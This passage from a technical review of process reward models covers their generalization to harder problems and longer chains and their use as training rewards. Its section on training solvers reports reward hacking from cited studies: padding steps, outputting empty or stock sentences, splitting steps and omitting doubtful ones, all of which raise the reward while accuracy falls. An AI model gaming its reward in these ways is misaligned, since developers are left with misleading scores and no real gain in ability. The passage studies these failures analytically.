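|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics PRM did at least as well as the code PRM with all three solvers. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that what a PRM learns from mathematics carries over to code. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Qwen2.5-72B already knew a lot about programming before either PRM was trained. The code PRM may also have been trained on worse labels, since language models wrote them. Best-of-N results also don't show whether either PRM judged individual steps correctly.

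The advantage over a majority vote shrinks as the solver gets better. The mathematics PRM's advantage is 4.7 points with the smallest solver, 2.4 with the larger one and 1.1 with the reasoning model. This fits the earlier finding that PRMs add little to a majority vote for reasoning models, though three solvers are too few to establish a trend.

Chen and colleagues also asked whether the PRM prefers certain patterns of reasoning. For each response, they multiplied the size of each parameter in a reference model by its gradient to measure how strongly that parameter was involved in processing the response. They then compared these measurements between responses to mathematics problems and responses to code problems. The similarity was 26.75 for responses in general and 30.95 for those the PRM selected. They conclude that PRMs prefer responses with similar underlying patterns, and show an example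 in which passages of rethinking received higher scores.

If PRMs do prefer familiar reasoning, they could undervalue a stronger solver that reasons in an unfamiliar way. But the measurement compares selected responses with each other, not with the PRM's training data. Correct responses might also resemble each other more than incorrect ones do, so a PRM that simply chose correct responses could produce the same result. The rethinking example is a single case, and it seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that PRMs often reject solutions with corrected mistakes.

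The study covers only mathematics and code. Lee and colleagues' comparison covers 14 subjects, but its training and test data came from the same benchmark, so it doesn't establish whether PRMs transfer to other fields.

### Can a verifier trained on easy problems grade hard ones?

A PRM might handle problems harder than its training data because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. It takes some searching to find the factors of 8,633, but anyone can multiply 97 by 89 to check them. So people could label solutions to problems they understand, train a verifier on those labels, and use it on problems too hard for them to label, an approach called easy-to-hard generalization.

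The argument assumes that checking remains easier than solving on hard problems, and that the verifier can recognise kinds of mistakes that rarely occur in easy ones. Either assumption could be false. The first is less obvious for a proof than for a multiplication, because a verifier may have to work through the other case itself to check the sentence "the other case is similar".

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* gave the original evidence in 2024. MATH problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. The researchers trained solvers and reward models on levels 1 to 3 and tested them on all five. Weighted voting, in which each solution's vote counts in proportion to its reward score, beat a plain majority vote, and the advantage was larger on the hard problems. A reward model with 7 billion parameters could improve the selection of answers from a solver with 34 billion.

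The results were weaker when the PRM supplied rewards for training a solver. A solver trained by reinforcement learning on easy problems, with rewards only for right answers, solved 14.1% of the 262 hard problems. Adding the PRM's rewards and the hard questions to the training raised this to 14.9%, or two more problems. The gain on a second dataset was also two problems.

The paper evaluates reward models by the answers they help select, not by how accurately they check steps. Its hard problems are only moderately harder than its easy ones, and all the problems come from the same dataset and have short answers. The results therefore support using a verifier trained on easy problems to rank solutions to somewhat harder ones, but they provide little evidence that it could find a subtle gap in an olympiad proof.

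Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, ran a more controlled test with code. Their verifiers see two to five programs for the same task and have to pick the only one that passes every test. In the training data, weak solvers wrote the programs, and the wrong programs passed at most half of the tests. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. In one test set, stronger solvers wrote the programs. In another, the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests, so they were nearly correct. This is how often the verifiers trained with the full method picked the right program:

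| Verifier size | Like the training data | Stronger solvers | Nearly correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 49.6% | 46.1% | 40.7% |
| 7 billion | 74.8% | 67.3% | 53.1% |
| 14 billion | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% |
| Random choice | 32.1% | 32.1% | 32.1% |

The verifiers scored 4 to 8 points lower with stronger solvers, and the two larger verifiers scored more than 20 points lower on nearly correct programs. If the same holds for reasoning steps, stronger solvers are harder to verify mainly because their remaining mistakes are subtler. All the verifiers still did better than chance on nearly correct programs, so some of what they learned from easy comparisons carried over.

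*Aletheia* tests verifiers that write out their reasoning and judge whole programs, not PRMs. "Hard" describes the comparison between programs rather than the programming problem, and the strong solvers were open models of at most 70 billion parameters. The verifiers trained only on easy comparisons, but the programs in hard ones could be difficult to tell apart even for a verifier trained on them, which could explain part of the drop.

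The PRMs mostly fail on Hard2Verify, which has harder problems and stronger solvers than the ones they were trained on. They rarely locate the first error in a leading model's proof. Pandit and colleagues also note that the general models that verify better are roughly the ones that are better at solving hard problems, so a verifier may need considerable solving ability of its own.

Pandit and colleagues are more optimistic that checking is easier than solving. They had each of the three solvers grade its own solutions, and for most problems the share of steps it graded correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. But this test is easy to pass, because marking every step correct would already make the two shares equal. To do better, a solver only has to flag more wrong steps than correct ones.

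Results from gpt-oss-20B, a fairly small open model, support the argument better. When it judged solutions step by step, it accepted 90% of the flawless ones and rejected 77% of the flawed ones, even though much stronger models had written them. A verifier can apparently be useful even when it is weaker than the solver. However, gpt-oss-20B is a general reasoning model, so its success doesn't show that training on labels for easy problems would be enough.

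## Is this the length-generalization failure known from transformers?

Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all language models and PRMs, often fail at length generalization, which means handling inputs longer than any in their training data. If a PRM trained on 20-step solutions misjudges a 500-step trace, it might be failing in the same way. But most research on this failure concerns models that produce an answer, and a PRM only checks one.

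### What a transformer does with position

A transformer splits text into tokens and builds a representation of each one over many layers. In every layer, an operation called attention compares a token with all earlier ones, gives them weights that add up to 1, and mixes in their information in proportion to those weights.

The comparison alone doesn't account for word order, so most transformers add a position encoding. An absolute encoding has a separate learned vector for each position. If training texts stop at position 4,096, training never adjusts the vector for position 4,097. A rotary encoding rotates pairs of numbers in each token's representation by an angle proportional to the token's position. When attention compares two tokens, their positions affect the result only through the difference between their angles, which depends on how far apart the tokens are.

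Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B uses a rotary encoding. Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B / config.json*, a settings file on a platform for sharing AI models, lists a maximum of 4,096 positions and a rotary base of 10,000. Each attention head has 64 rotating pairs. For tokens at positions m and n, the angle of pair i, in radians, is

$$(m-n)\cdot 10000^{-i/64}, \qquad i = 0, \dots, 63$$

The fastest pair turns by one radian per token. The slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a turn, so it covers only 27 degrees within 4,096 tokens. If a step refers back 12,000 tokens, that pair's angle is 79 degrees, far outside that range. Of the 64 pairs, 18 never complete a turn within 4,096 tokens.

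Long inputs also dilute attention. Suppose the one relevant token among n gets a score 8 points higher than every other token. Its weight is then e⁸/(e⁸ + n − 1), which is 86% among 500 tokens, 43% among 4,000 and 5% among 60,000. A larger gap in scores would fix this, but training on short texts doesn't push the network to learn a larger gap than those texts require.

### Adding longer numbers

Addition is the classic example of length-generalization failure in transformers. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) describes transformers that add 16-digit numbers almost perfectly but fail on 32-digit ones. Accuracy drops suddenly just past the training length.

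If each digit is one token and every training number has 16 digits, the two digits in a column are always 17 tokens apart, so a model can learn to look back 17 tokens. With 32-digit numbers the distance is 33, and the rule picks out the wrong digit.

According to Wei, better position encodings have let transformers handle inputs up to two or three times the training length. Wei's own network applies one small local rule repeatedly until the result stops changing. After training on 16-digit numbers, it added million-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, so neural networks don't inevitably fail to generalize to longer inputs. Wei derives the design from speculative analogies with physics. A purely local rule suits addition much better than proof checking, where a step may depend on a definition from thousands of tokens earlier.

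### Trained on four letters, tested on five

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, produced the same failure on a tiny scale. They trained models from scratch to transform strings of letters. One transformation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and another moves the first letter to the end. Applying the first to ABCD gives NOPQ, and applying the second to that gives OPQN.

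Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three and five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. Models trained on only one number of operations also failed when that number changed. The pattern held in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B showed similar trends.

This is a severe test because every training output has four letters, so the rule "always write four letters" fits the data as well as the intended rule does. PRM training sets contain chains of many lengths, so a PRM is less likely to learn a rule this crude.

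Zhao and colleagues also prove that the expected test loss is at most the training loss, plus 2B times the distance between the training and test distributions, plus a small sampling term, where B is the largest possible loss. If none of the test lengths occur in training, the distance is 1 and this bound exceeds B, so it gives no information, and the evidence for the failure comes from the experiment.

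### When short training chains are enough

For some tasks, training on short chains is provably enough for a transformer to handle longer ones. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen et al., 2025) studies state tracking, in which the model starts from a known state, applies a list of moves, and writes down the state after each one. The transformer it analyzes has one layer and no position encoding, and it learns by ordinary gradient descent.

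How far the network generalizes depends on the moves. On a clock with six hours, exactly one move takes the hand from 2 to 5. In tasks like this, attention concentrates sharply on the facts that matter for the next step, and the network generalizes from chains of a fixed short length to much longer ones. With five cards, 24 different shuffles take the second card to the fifth position. In tasks like this, other facts also look relevant and draw attention away, and the network only generalizes to a constant multiple of its training length.

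Huang and colleagues also prove that self-training removes this limit in their setting. In each round, the network solves problems twice as long as before and then trains on its own solutions. Going from length 4 to length 1,024 takes eight rounds.

### A limit on chains of any length

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit involving the complexity class TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve at every input size, using a reasonable number of gates, including gates that take a majority vote. Multiplication and sorting are in TC⁰, but tracking a sequence of five-card shuffles probably isn't, because it seems to require working through the shuffles one after another.

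A transformer that answers immediately can't solve problems outside TC⁰, because it has a fixed number of layers. Writing out a chain of thought removes that limit in principle, because each step can build on the last. But Kraus and colleagues show that, with standard position encodings and a finite alphabet, chains of thought that generalize to longer lengths can again solve only problems in TC⁰.

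The theorem describes an idealized learner and relies on C-RASP, a formal language that has been good at predicting which tasks transformers generalize on. For a problem outside TC⁰, it implies that generalization fails for some way of increasing the test length, but not that a particular model fails at twice its training length.

Two operations cause the trouble:

- **Repeated copying.** To copy 0101010, a model has to know how far it has got, and the last few symbols don't reveal that.
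- **Finding the last occurrence.** If a variable has changed five times, the model has to find its latest value among several similar entries.

Giving every position its own marker token solves the copying problem, because the model can match markers instead of counting positions. For the second problem, the chain records each change with both the old and the new value. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the record is 0→1, 1→0, 0→1. There are two changes to 1 and one change away from it, so the cell now contains 1. The model only has to count entries, not find the last one. With this format and an unlimited supply of markers, length-generalizing chains can carry out any computation. A real model has a finite context, so it needs only finitely many markers.

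Kraus and colleagues tested this on transformers with 25 million parameters. Keeping a record of changes let the models generalize to twice the training length when deciding whether a string has an even number of ones, a task on which an ordinary chain of thought failed. On card shuffles, markers alone let them generalize to 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes helped further. Existing models with 7 to 70 billion parameters also did better on long inputs when the prompt used numbers as markers.

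These results don't contradict the self-training proof, even though card shuffling is probably outside TC⁰. Kraus and colleagues note that Huang and colleagues' setup also labels the steps with identifiers from a growing set, which is the same kind of remedy.

### A bound for composed steps

A model that has learned every individual step may be able to combine them in longer chains. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove that

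$$R_{\text{final}} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

Here R_final is the expected loss on the final answer, R_i is the expected loss on step i when all earlier steps are right, k is the number of tokens per step, and B is again the largest possible loss. A model that is good enough at each step will be good at the whole chain, even if it has never seen such a chain. The sum can still grow in proportion to T, and they construct a task where it does because every mistake reaches the answer.

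The bound is loose. With 100 steps of 50 tokens, it is informative only if the average loss per step is below about 0.00014. The experiments are more encouraging, since models trained on short chains handled longer ones, provided they wrote out the current state. The training data here covered every kind of step that the longer chains needed, so this result need not conflict with Zhao and colleagues' results.

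The theorem also avoids the problem of position. The model's input is only the most recent m tokens, which must contain everything the next step needs, so a longer chain never produces a longer input. An ordinary PRM reads all the earlier steps, so by step 500 its input can be far longer than anything in training, even if the step itself resembles steps from training.

### Solving compared with checking

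Suppose a solver writes 7 × 8 = 54 in step 5. Later steps then use 54, so this one error can make the rest of the chain wrong. A discriminative PRM that wrongly accepts step 5 can still score step 6 correctly, because its score for step 5 isn't part of its input at step 6.

A PRM's step scores aren't fully separate. When it scores step 6, attention uses the representations it computed for step 5, so a misreading of step 5 can affect the score for step 6. A PRM's mistakes also affect later steps when it chooses steps during search. *Verify to Amplify* analyses a procedure that builds a chain one approved step at a time. A wrongly accepted step becomes part of the chain and can leave no correct way to continue, while a wrongly rejected step can make the procedure stop before completing the chain.

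The TC⁰ limit also affects the two tasks differently, though this is an inference from the theory that no one has tested on PRMs. A discriminative PRM computes each score in a single pass, so it can't go beyond TC⁰ even on short chains. But if the solver writes out all five cards after every shuffle, the PRM only has to compare each arrangement with the one before. It can make all these comparisons in parallel, well within TC⁰. If the solver instead writes "after these 200 shuffles, the ace is on top" as a single step, the PRM has to track 200 shuffles in a fixed number of layers. The theory therefore predicts more trouble with steps that skip work than with chains of many small steps.

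The PRM still has to find the earlier facts that a step relies on, and *ContextPRM* (2025) describes this as getting harder as the context grows. Finding the most recent value of a quantity could be a particular problem in thinking traces. In the invented trace about multiples of 2 and 3, the solver first counts 83 numbers and later corrects this to 67. A PRM that retrieves the 83 would reject a later step that rightly uses 67. In a tidy solution a quantity rarely changes value, so a PRM can learn to use any earlier mention and still do well in training. This too is an inference, but it would explain some false alarms after corrections even if unfamiliar positions played no part.

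In learning theory, *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) shows how to learn a verifier that is guaranteed never to accept a faulty chain and to accept the reference solutions to most problems, if the set of possible steps is finite. "Most" refers to problems from the same source as the training problems, so the guarantee doesn't cover harder problems that need longer chains.

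### Verifiers that write

Besides misjudging the solution it is checking, a generative verifier can make a mistake early in its written check and build on it, as a solver can in its solution.

*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) compared models that write a proof before deciding whether a statement in propositional logic is true with models that answer directly. Both kinds trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and were then tested on statements with longer proofs.

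The models that wrote proofs usually did better on varied statements with fairly short proofs, but worse on narrow families of statements with long proofs. On a version of the pigeonhole principle, which says that some pigeons must share a hole if there are more pigeons than holes, the 7-billion-parameter model did up to 50 percentage points worse when it wrote proofs than when it didn't. Writing proofs generally reduced wrong verdicts, but the models often failed to finish long proofs.

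A discriminative PRM resembles the models that answer directly, but those models were given only the statement, whereas a PRM also gets the solver's reasoning. Pigeonhole statements are also very similar to one another, so the direct answers may have relied on a shortcut that wouldn't exist in ordinary mathematics. The result is therefore a weak basis for preferring discriminative PRMs, though it is a good reason to watch for checks that run on without reaching a verdict.

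Other evidence favours writing out the checks. Venkatkrishna and colleagues found that code verifiers with 7 and 14 billion parameters kept improving as the limit on their written reasoning in training rose to 16,000 tokens. This shows that long written checks can help, but it doesn't test length generalization, because the verifiers had trained at the lengths they used. On DeltaBench, He and colleagues found no such benefit for early reasoning models. As critics, o1-preview and o1-mini had F1 scores of 27.0% and 19.9%, against 37.8% for the non-reasoning model GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5's strong results on Hard2Verify suggest that this was a weakness of those models and not of written checking in general.

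### The context window

Some PRMs face a more basic limit, the context window, which is the maximum input length. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has a window of 4,096 tokens, which must hold the problem and the whole chain. Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5 Math 7B SHARP Step* gives the same limit for another PRM built on a Qwen2.5-Math model.

Thinking traces are often longer than the Qwen PRM's window. Even the average DeltaBench trace slightly exceeds it. *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (2026) reports that Phi-4-reasoning's traces average about 12,900 tokens, with 5% longer than 31,600. Some current models write 54,000 to 68,000 tokens on hard mathematics, which is 13 to 17 times the length of the window.

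What happens then depends on the software around the PRM:

- It can refuse the input.
- It can cut the text. Cutting the beginning removes the problem and the definitions, and cutting the end removes the answer.
- It can carry on past the limit. A rotary encoding has an angle for every position, so the PRM still outputs scores, and nothing in them warns the user that the positions are unfamiliar.

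The token limit is easy to change in the settings file. *Conditional Advantage Estimation for Reinforcement Learning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes raising it from 4,096 to 16,384 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B because more than 30% of the model's outputs were being cut off. That model was a solver still in training, so it could adapt to the longer texts, whereas a finished PRM would need more training to adapt.

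Stretching the window can also make a model less accurate on short inputs. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, extended a generative reward model's window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens in two standard ways, one of which rescales the positions without any training. Both helped somewhat on long inputs but clearly hurt accuracy on short ones.

A model can also judge poorly on inputs that fit within its context window. Tang and colleagues had four generative models choose the better of two responses to a question about a long text. With texts under 1,000 tokens, most did well, and one was right almost every time. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below the 50% expected from guessing. These models were not PRMs, and most of the input's length came from source material rather than reasoning. Some of the drop was a failure to follow instructions. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on one task at 128,000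 tokens, which is too low for guessing, and the researchers found that models often broke the required answer format on long inputs. A discriminative PRM can't fail in that way because it only outputs a number.

### Which PRM failures does this explain?

These are judgments about the failures described so far, since none of the theory was developed for PRMs:

| Observed failure | Is it a length-generalization failure? |
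|---|---|
| Small multiplication checkers reject most correct steps once numbers have 9 or 10 digits | Very likely. The numbers are just longer than those in training, as in the addition example. |
| Lee and colleagues' generative PRM gains less in subjects with long solutions | Possibly. It writes long checks, but training on longer chains helped only slightly. |
| PRMs reject solutions with corrected mistakes | Mostly not. Training that stops at the first error is a simpler explanation, though retrieving outdated values could contribute. |
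| PRMs give wordier steps higher scores | No. This happens in solutions of a few hundred tokens. |
| The best PRM falls from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify | No. The solutions have about nine steps. |
| Long flawless chains fail more often when every step must pass | Not necessarily. A constant false-alarm rate is enough. |

The context window is the most obvious reason to expect PRMs to have trouble with thinking traces, but there is little direct evidence that it causes any. PRM scores on longer DeltaBench traces are low but roughly level, which is weak evidence against a breakdown past 4,096 tokens.

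The PRM's context window might also explain the strangely low scores of the reasoning models in Dontsov and colleagues' search experiment, but this is a guess that assumes the researchers limited every chain to fit that window.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of distance from the effects of difficulty and style. Researchers could take short solutions that a PRM judges correctly and insert harmless, correct text between a step and the fact it depends on. The problem, the solver and the step would stay the same, and only the distance would grow. Tang and colleagues build training data for their reward models in a similar way. They get a judgment based on only the relevant passages, then add irrelevant ones until the text reaches the target length.

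## What happens when a solver is trained to raise the process reward?

In reinforcement learning, the solver trains on its own attempts. It writes several solutions to a problem, the PRM scores their steps, and the training algorithm makes steps with better-than-average returns more likely and the others less likely. The return of step t is usually the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the chain:

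$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} r_i$$

Training a solver to raise the process reward is a much harder test of a PRM than best-of-N is. Best-of-N picks one of a few ordinary solutions, so a PRM's mistake matters only if it affects one of those. Training repeats the selection over hundreds or thousands of updates, and each update starts from a solver that earlier updates have already pushed toward higher scores. If the PRM overrates some kind of text, the solver will write more of it, even if nothing like it was in the PRM's training data. This is called reward hacking, where the reward rises without any improvement in what the developers wanted.

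Training can also make the chains longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a solver, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards only for right answers and correct formatting. Its responses grew steadily longer, and the researchers raised the response limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens partway through. A PRM supplying rewards in such a run would have to judge much longer chains at the end than at the start, so testing it only on text the solver wrote before training wouldn't be enough.

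### Sums pay for extra steps

If every step earns a positive reward, adding up the rewards pays the solver for writing more steps. Here are three solutions to an imaginary problem:

| Solution | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 correct steps, each scored 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| The same 4 steps plus 6 harmless restatements, each scored 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| 9 correct steps scored 0.9 and a wrong one scored 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.1 |

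Under the sum, the long wrong solution earns more than twice as much as the short correct one. Under the minimum, padding earns nothing.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a training method called PURE on the minimum. If step w has the lowest score, every step up to and including w gets r_w as its return, and later steps get zero. In practice, they multiply each reward by a weight that is larger for lower scores and then add up the results:

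$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\, r_i, \qquad \tau = 0.1$$

This total, like Jia and colleagues' weighted average, is close to the lowest step score only on short chains. If one step scores 0.4 and all the others score 0.9, the total is 0.43 for 10 steps, 0.60 for 100 and 0.84 for 1,000.

Cheng and colleagues trained their own PRM on PRM800K. When they trained a solver on the summed rewards, training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the solver's average benchmark score had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. The solver learned to write preparatory remarks and skip the solution, because the remarks scored well and attempts at the solution often didn't. Writing more didn't always raise the reward, since the PRM could give negative scores to wrong steps.

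The minimum worked much better. These are average scores over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Solver | Before training | Answer checks only | PRM only (minimum) | PRM plus some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

In the last column, the PRM scored solutions to all 8,000 problems, and the solver also got a reward for right answers on about 800 of them. This combination had the highest score with all three solvers. Its five-point advantage over answer checks in the bottom row is less reliable than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from one contest, AMC 2023, where the score rose from 60% to 82.5%.

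Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, so the PRM-only column doesn't show that every PRM-only run eventually went wrong. In the run they describe in most detail, the process reward kept rising around update 270 while the share of right answers fell sharply. The solver had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A discriminative PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so its score can't reflect that no solution follows. Without some known correct answers to check against, a developer might not notice when to stop training.

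Using the minimum step score to score a chain removes the reward for padding, but it also favors shorter solutions, because every extra step is another chance of a low score. Even if the reward model wrongly flags only 2% of correct steps, most correct 100-step chains will contain a flagged step, so an empty answer with no flagged steps would earn a higher reward than most of them.

Training can still fail when some answers are checked. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards and kept the answer checks. At update 361, a few long, highly repetitive solutions with correct answers appeared, and training collapsed within five updates. The PRM didn't penalise the repetition, which they attribute to the lack of such examples in its training data.

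### High rewards, few right answers

In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter solver on 2024 AIME problems, using only PRM scores as the reward. They report process rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

The solver failed differently with each of the two PRMs. With a small Skywork PRM and the last step's score as the reward, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one problem out of 30. The solver wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the minimum step score as the reward, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The solver had learned to always respond: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a PRM that detects the first error has nothing to flag.

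The important finding is that the reward rose almost to its maximum while accuracy stayed low. The low accuracy is unsurprising, because AIME problems are very hard for a solver this small and there was little correct reasoning to reinforce. The difficulty of the problems may also explain why this solver collapsed so much sooner than the one in *Stop Summation*. If nearly every real attempt at a solution contains an error, avoiding mathematics is the easiest way to get a high minimum score.

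To measure how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model reword the Skywork-trained solver's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, but fell to 0.472 when the trained solver's solutions were reworded. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered a larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that the solver learned to exploit a weakness that ordinary text rarely triggers.

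The other 57% remained after the rewording, but it could include content that the PRM wrongly scores highly, so it isn't necessarily better reasoning. The 43% applies to only one PRM, and not to the Qwen run, where there was no mathematics to reword.

### Do the scores follow the steps or the answer?

In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the scores of two PRMs correlated much more strongly with whether the final answer was right than with whether the steps were valid, although process rewards are supposed to add something to a check of the final answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions, which were to mathematics and programming problems, and human raters judged the steps with help from arithmetic checkers and code execution. Flawed solutions that reached the right answer by luck scored about as high as good solutions, and sound solutions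 that narrowly missed the answer scored about as low as thoroughly bad ones.

The result for lucky guesses is more worrying, because training on such scores would reinforce flawed reasoning. The result for near-misses is harder to interpret, because if a solution's score is its lowest step score, one slip near the end should give it a low score, however good the rest is.

Wang and colleagues suggest that PRMs inherit this bias from training data that developers filtered by final answer. That explanation doesn't fit one of the two PRMs they tested, which was trained on PRM800K's human step labels, mostly on solutions with wrong answers. A simpler possibility is that the PRM can often detect whether an answer looks right but misses subtle errors in the steps before it.

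### Why DeepSeek did without PRMs

DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which summarises DeepSeek's account of its failed early attempts with PRMs, gives two more reasons: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

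The strongest evidence for DeepSeek's decision not to use a PRM is that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training without one. DeepSeek did use reward models for general tasks such as writing, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Those models scored helpfulness and safety, not reasoning steps. None of this is a controlled comparison with a PRM, and it doesn't rule out a more limited role for one.

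Retraining the PRM matters because a fixed one becomes outdated as the solver changes. If the solver judged its own work, the judge would change with it, but it might be too lenient. On one olympiad problem in *Is PRM Necessary?*, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 39 of its own 64 solutions, and only 10 of those 39 were correct.

### Letting the final answer decide

Several newer methods keep the answer check as the main reward and give the PRM a smaller role. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the PRM only to find the first error in solutions with wrong answers. A right solution gets a value of 1. In a wrong one, the steps before the first error get 0.5 and everything after that gets 0.

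A solver might write one right solution and one wrong solution of the same length, with the first error halfway through the wrong one. If each step scores 1 in the right solution, 0.5 before the error in the wrong one and 0 from the error onward, the average across both solutions is 0.625. Subtracting that average leaves +0.375 for steps in the right solution, −0.125 for the sound first half of the wrong one and −0.625 for its second half. An answer check alone would treat both halves of the wrong solution equally. If both solutions are wrong in this way, the sound halves get +0.25 and the rest −0.25, whereas an answer check would give the solver nothing to learn from.

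These are average scores over eight mathematics benchmarks:

| Solver | Answer checks only | Average PRM score mixed into the reward | PRM finds the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking switched off | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

The gains over answer checks are small (1.4 to 1.9 points) but appear with all three solvers. Mixing the PRM's raw scores into the reward made all three worse than answer checks alone. The PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the same model that rewarded an empty sentence in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, so its effect on training depends heavily on how developers use its scores.

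Even this limited use led to some reward hacking. When Liu and colleagues rewarded the whole sound prefix, the solver split its work into more and more steps. A large step containing an error became several small steps, most of which counted as correct. They greatly reduced the splitting by withholding the reward from the last part of the prefix, a stretch as long as the question.

Liu and colleagues also argue theoretically for using this reward on long chains. In an idealised tree of H steps where correct paths are rare, the number of samples needed to learn grows roughly as 2^H with answer rewards alone, but roughly in proportion to H with prefix rewards. However, the bound does not account for a PRM putting the first error in the wrong place, which happens more often the later the error comes.

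Still, false alarms do less harm here than under the minimum. If the PRM flags a step too early, some correct steps lose their partial credit, but a correct solution keeps its full reward. If the PRM flagged the first step of every wrong solution, the method would be close to checking answers alone. Misses are worse because they give partial credit to wrong steps.

The experimental evidence that these prefixes are useful is not conclusive. On 8 of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, all 32 of the solver's attempts failed, but at least one continuation from a sound prefix succeeded. However, the researchers sampled 32 continuations from each prefix, which gave a problem up to 1,024 further attempts, so some of those successes may just reflect the extra tries.

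In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) keep the PRM's scores, but from each wrong solution's score they subtract the average for wrong solutions to the same problem. In one example, the solver had to find the largest value of an expression in four variables. It treated all four as equal and got 3/4, but the right answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The reasoning looked orderly, and the PRM gave it 0.736. The wrong solutions averaged 0.643, so this one kept a bonus of only 0.093.

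With eight solutions per problem in training, this method reached 74.9% on MATH-500 and 59.0% on AMC 2023. Training on answers alone, with 16 solutions per problem, reached 69.7% and 52.0%. The chains averaged only 12 to 18 steps, so the results don't show whether the method works on thinking traces. If every solution to a hard problem is wrong, the answer check can't separate them, and training makes the ones with above-average PRM scores more likely.

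Better step labels wouldn't remove every incentive to pad. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter solver on GSM8K. Instead of using a PRM, they compared the solver's steps with reference solutions and used the share that matched as the process reward. A solver can also raise this kind of reward by padding. If three of its four steps are right, adding two more right steps raises its score from 75% to 83%.

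| Reward | Accuracy | Difference from reference length | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 3.6 steps | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 6.5 steps | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 3.5 steps | 60% |

Rewarding only the steps gave the highest accuracy but also longer solutions with less valid reasoning, even though the researchers penalised very long chains. Giving the answer a small share of the reward fixed most of these problems with little loss of accuracy. The last two columns come from only 45 questions. The trend also isn't smooth, since accuracy with 10% of the reward for steps and 90% for the answer was 49.3%, lower than with the answer alone.

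### What the solver leaves out

A PRM scores only what the solver writes, so process rewards could also affect what the solver leaves out. A solver that can reach the answer without writing down a doubtful step could raise its process reward by omitting that step, without reasoning any better. Phan and colleagues' experiments with inserted mistakes suggest this is possible, since solvers often gave the right final answer without correcting the mistake in the trace. DeepSeek partly guarded against this kind of pressure by scoring helpfulness only on the final summary, although its safety reward model still evaluated the reasoning.

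## Which ways of building step verifiers hold up better on long chains?

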